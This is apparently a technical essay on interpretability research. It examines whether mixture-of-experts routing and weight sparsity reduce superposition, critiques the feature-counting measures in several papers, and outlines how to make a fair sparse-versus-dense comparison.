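Mixture-of-experts models send each input to only a few of their experts, so most features never interact. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested whether this reduces superposition in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They compared an ordinary dense layer with networks that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 1, 2 or 5 experts active per input. The dense network held the most features per dimension,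 and the number fell as experts were added.

The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature rarity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The networks that held fewer features were therefore also worse at the task, so this comparison does not support the paper's claim that routing may improve interpretability without sacrificing performance.

There is a problem with the measure too. For experts with m dimensions and weights Wₑ, of which k are active, it is

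features per dimension = (1/k) × sum over experts of pₑ‖Wₑ‖² ÷ m

The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that expert e is used and as the router's average weight on it. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average. But the weights already add up to 1, so dividing them by k would lower the figure by a factor of 2 for the network with 10 experts and 5 for the one with 20, regardless of what the networks had learned. This ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the one with 4 experts, because the latter has only one active expert.

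The measure also leaves out the router, which reads all 100 features before the experts compress them. The router can choose five of the 20 experts in 15,504 ways, and each choice limits which features the output can contain. That choice may carry some of the information that the dense network stores in overlapping directions.

Studies of real language models have compared readability but not effective dimension. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained probes to detect concepts from a few neurons in the OLMo family of open models. Single-neuron probes often did nearly as well as larger ones in mixture-of-experts models, but much worse in dense models. The paper takes this as a sign of less superposition. The result is more direct evidence that concepts line up with neurons, which could happen even if the number of features per dimension were the same.

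Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, come closest to meeting one requirement of a fair comparison, equal loss. They trained transformers on Python code with as few as one in a thousand weights allowed to be nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, the smallest circuits that could do the task were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

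The activations of the residual stream, which was not constrained directly, also became sparser as the weights did. This was measured by kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are large. The result is some evidence that the complexity did not simply move into the residual stream, but kurtosis depends on the choice of axes, so it cannot replace a count of features. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions, and the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability.

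*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an automated method to describe single weights. In sparse models, the method found descriptions that held up on new text for up to 20 to 30% of the nonzero weights that matter most to the loss, compared with 0 to 3% in dense models. Most of the important weights in sparse models still lack such a description.

### What a fair comparison needs

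Fitting a dictionary to the constrained layer in each network and comparing F would prove little, even if F were lower in the constrained network. The invented figures below illustrate why.

| Site | Ordinary network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, before normalisation | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| The same neurons, after normalisation | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Residual stream | 3,000 | 4,500 |
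| Attention output | 600 | 900 |

From the first row alone, the constraint seems to have removed more than 60% of the features. The second row shows that most of them were still present at low strength, and the other rows show that the network relies more on sites that the constraint did not touch. A comparison therefore has to cover every site, before and after each normalisation step, as well as the router's choices if the network has one. The rows cannot simply be added together, because the residual stream carries a feature through many layers and the total would count it each time. A dictionary fitted to several sites at once could avoid this repeated counting, and Bereska and colleagues suggest building one.

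The two networks also need the same loss on the same text. Dropout and expert routing both lowered the count in toy networks that had become worse at their task, and we should expect a network that has learned less to hold fewer features.

It is hard to keep the dictionary procedure the same for both networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the number of features a layer holds per dimension depends on the method for reading them back, how the features are distributed and the error allowed. Researchers should therefore fix the type of dictionary, its width and the amount of training, use several random seeds, and report how much variance each dictionary leaves unexplained. If the dictionary leaves 30% unexplained for the constrained network and 10% for the unconstrained one, a lower F for the constrained network may only mean that its dictionary missed more features.

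The same settings can also behave differently in the two networks. If one has activations twice as large, its squared error is four times as large but an L1 penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half its usual effect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* removes this difference by rescaling each network's activations before fitting. Reporting F and N separately also helps. If a layer with 4,000 effective features is widened from 1,000 neurons to 4,000, the ratio F/N falls from 4 to 1 even though the number of features hasn't changed. This matters for weight-sparse models, whose designers can add neurons without adding any nonzero weights.

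Each network needs an untrained copy as a control, like the randomised ones that Heap and colleagues used, because a constraint can change the count before any learning. If a layer lets only a few of its neurons fire, its activations are sparse even when the weights are random. The difference in counts between each trained network and its untrained copy is more informative than the raw counts.

PC1 also needs separate treatment. Researchers can report its share of the variance, remove it, and compute both measures on what is left. A dominant direction distorts F less than the participation ratio because F uses the latents' strengths rather than their squares. However, latents that reconstruct massive activations can still account for a large share of the total.

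Much of the material for a small version of this experiment already exists. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have released the weights of their sparse models, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* uses a sparse and a dense model, both trained on simple stories. Someone would have to check that the two have the same loss, then fit the same dictionaries to every site in both.
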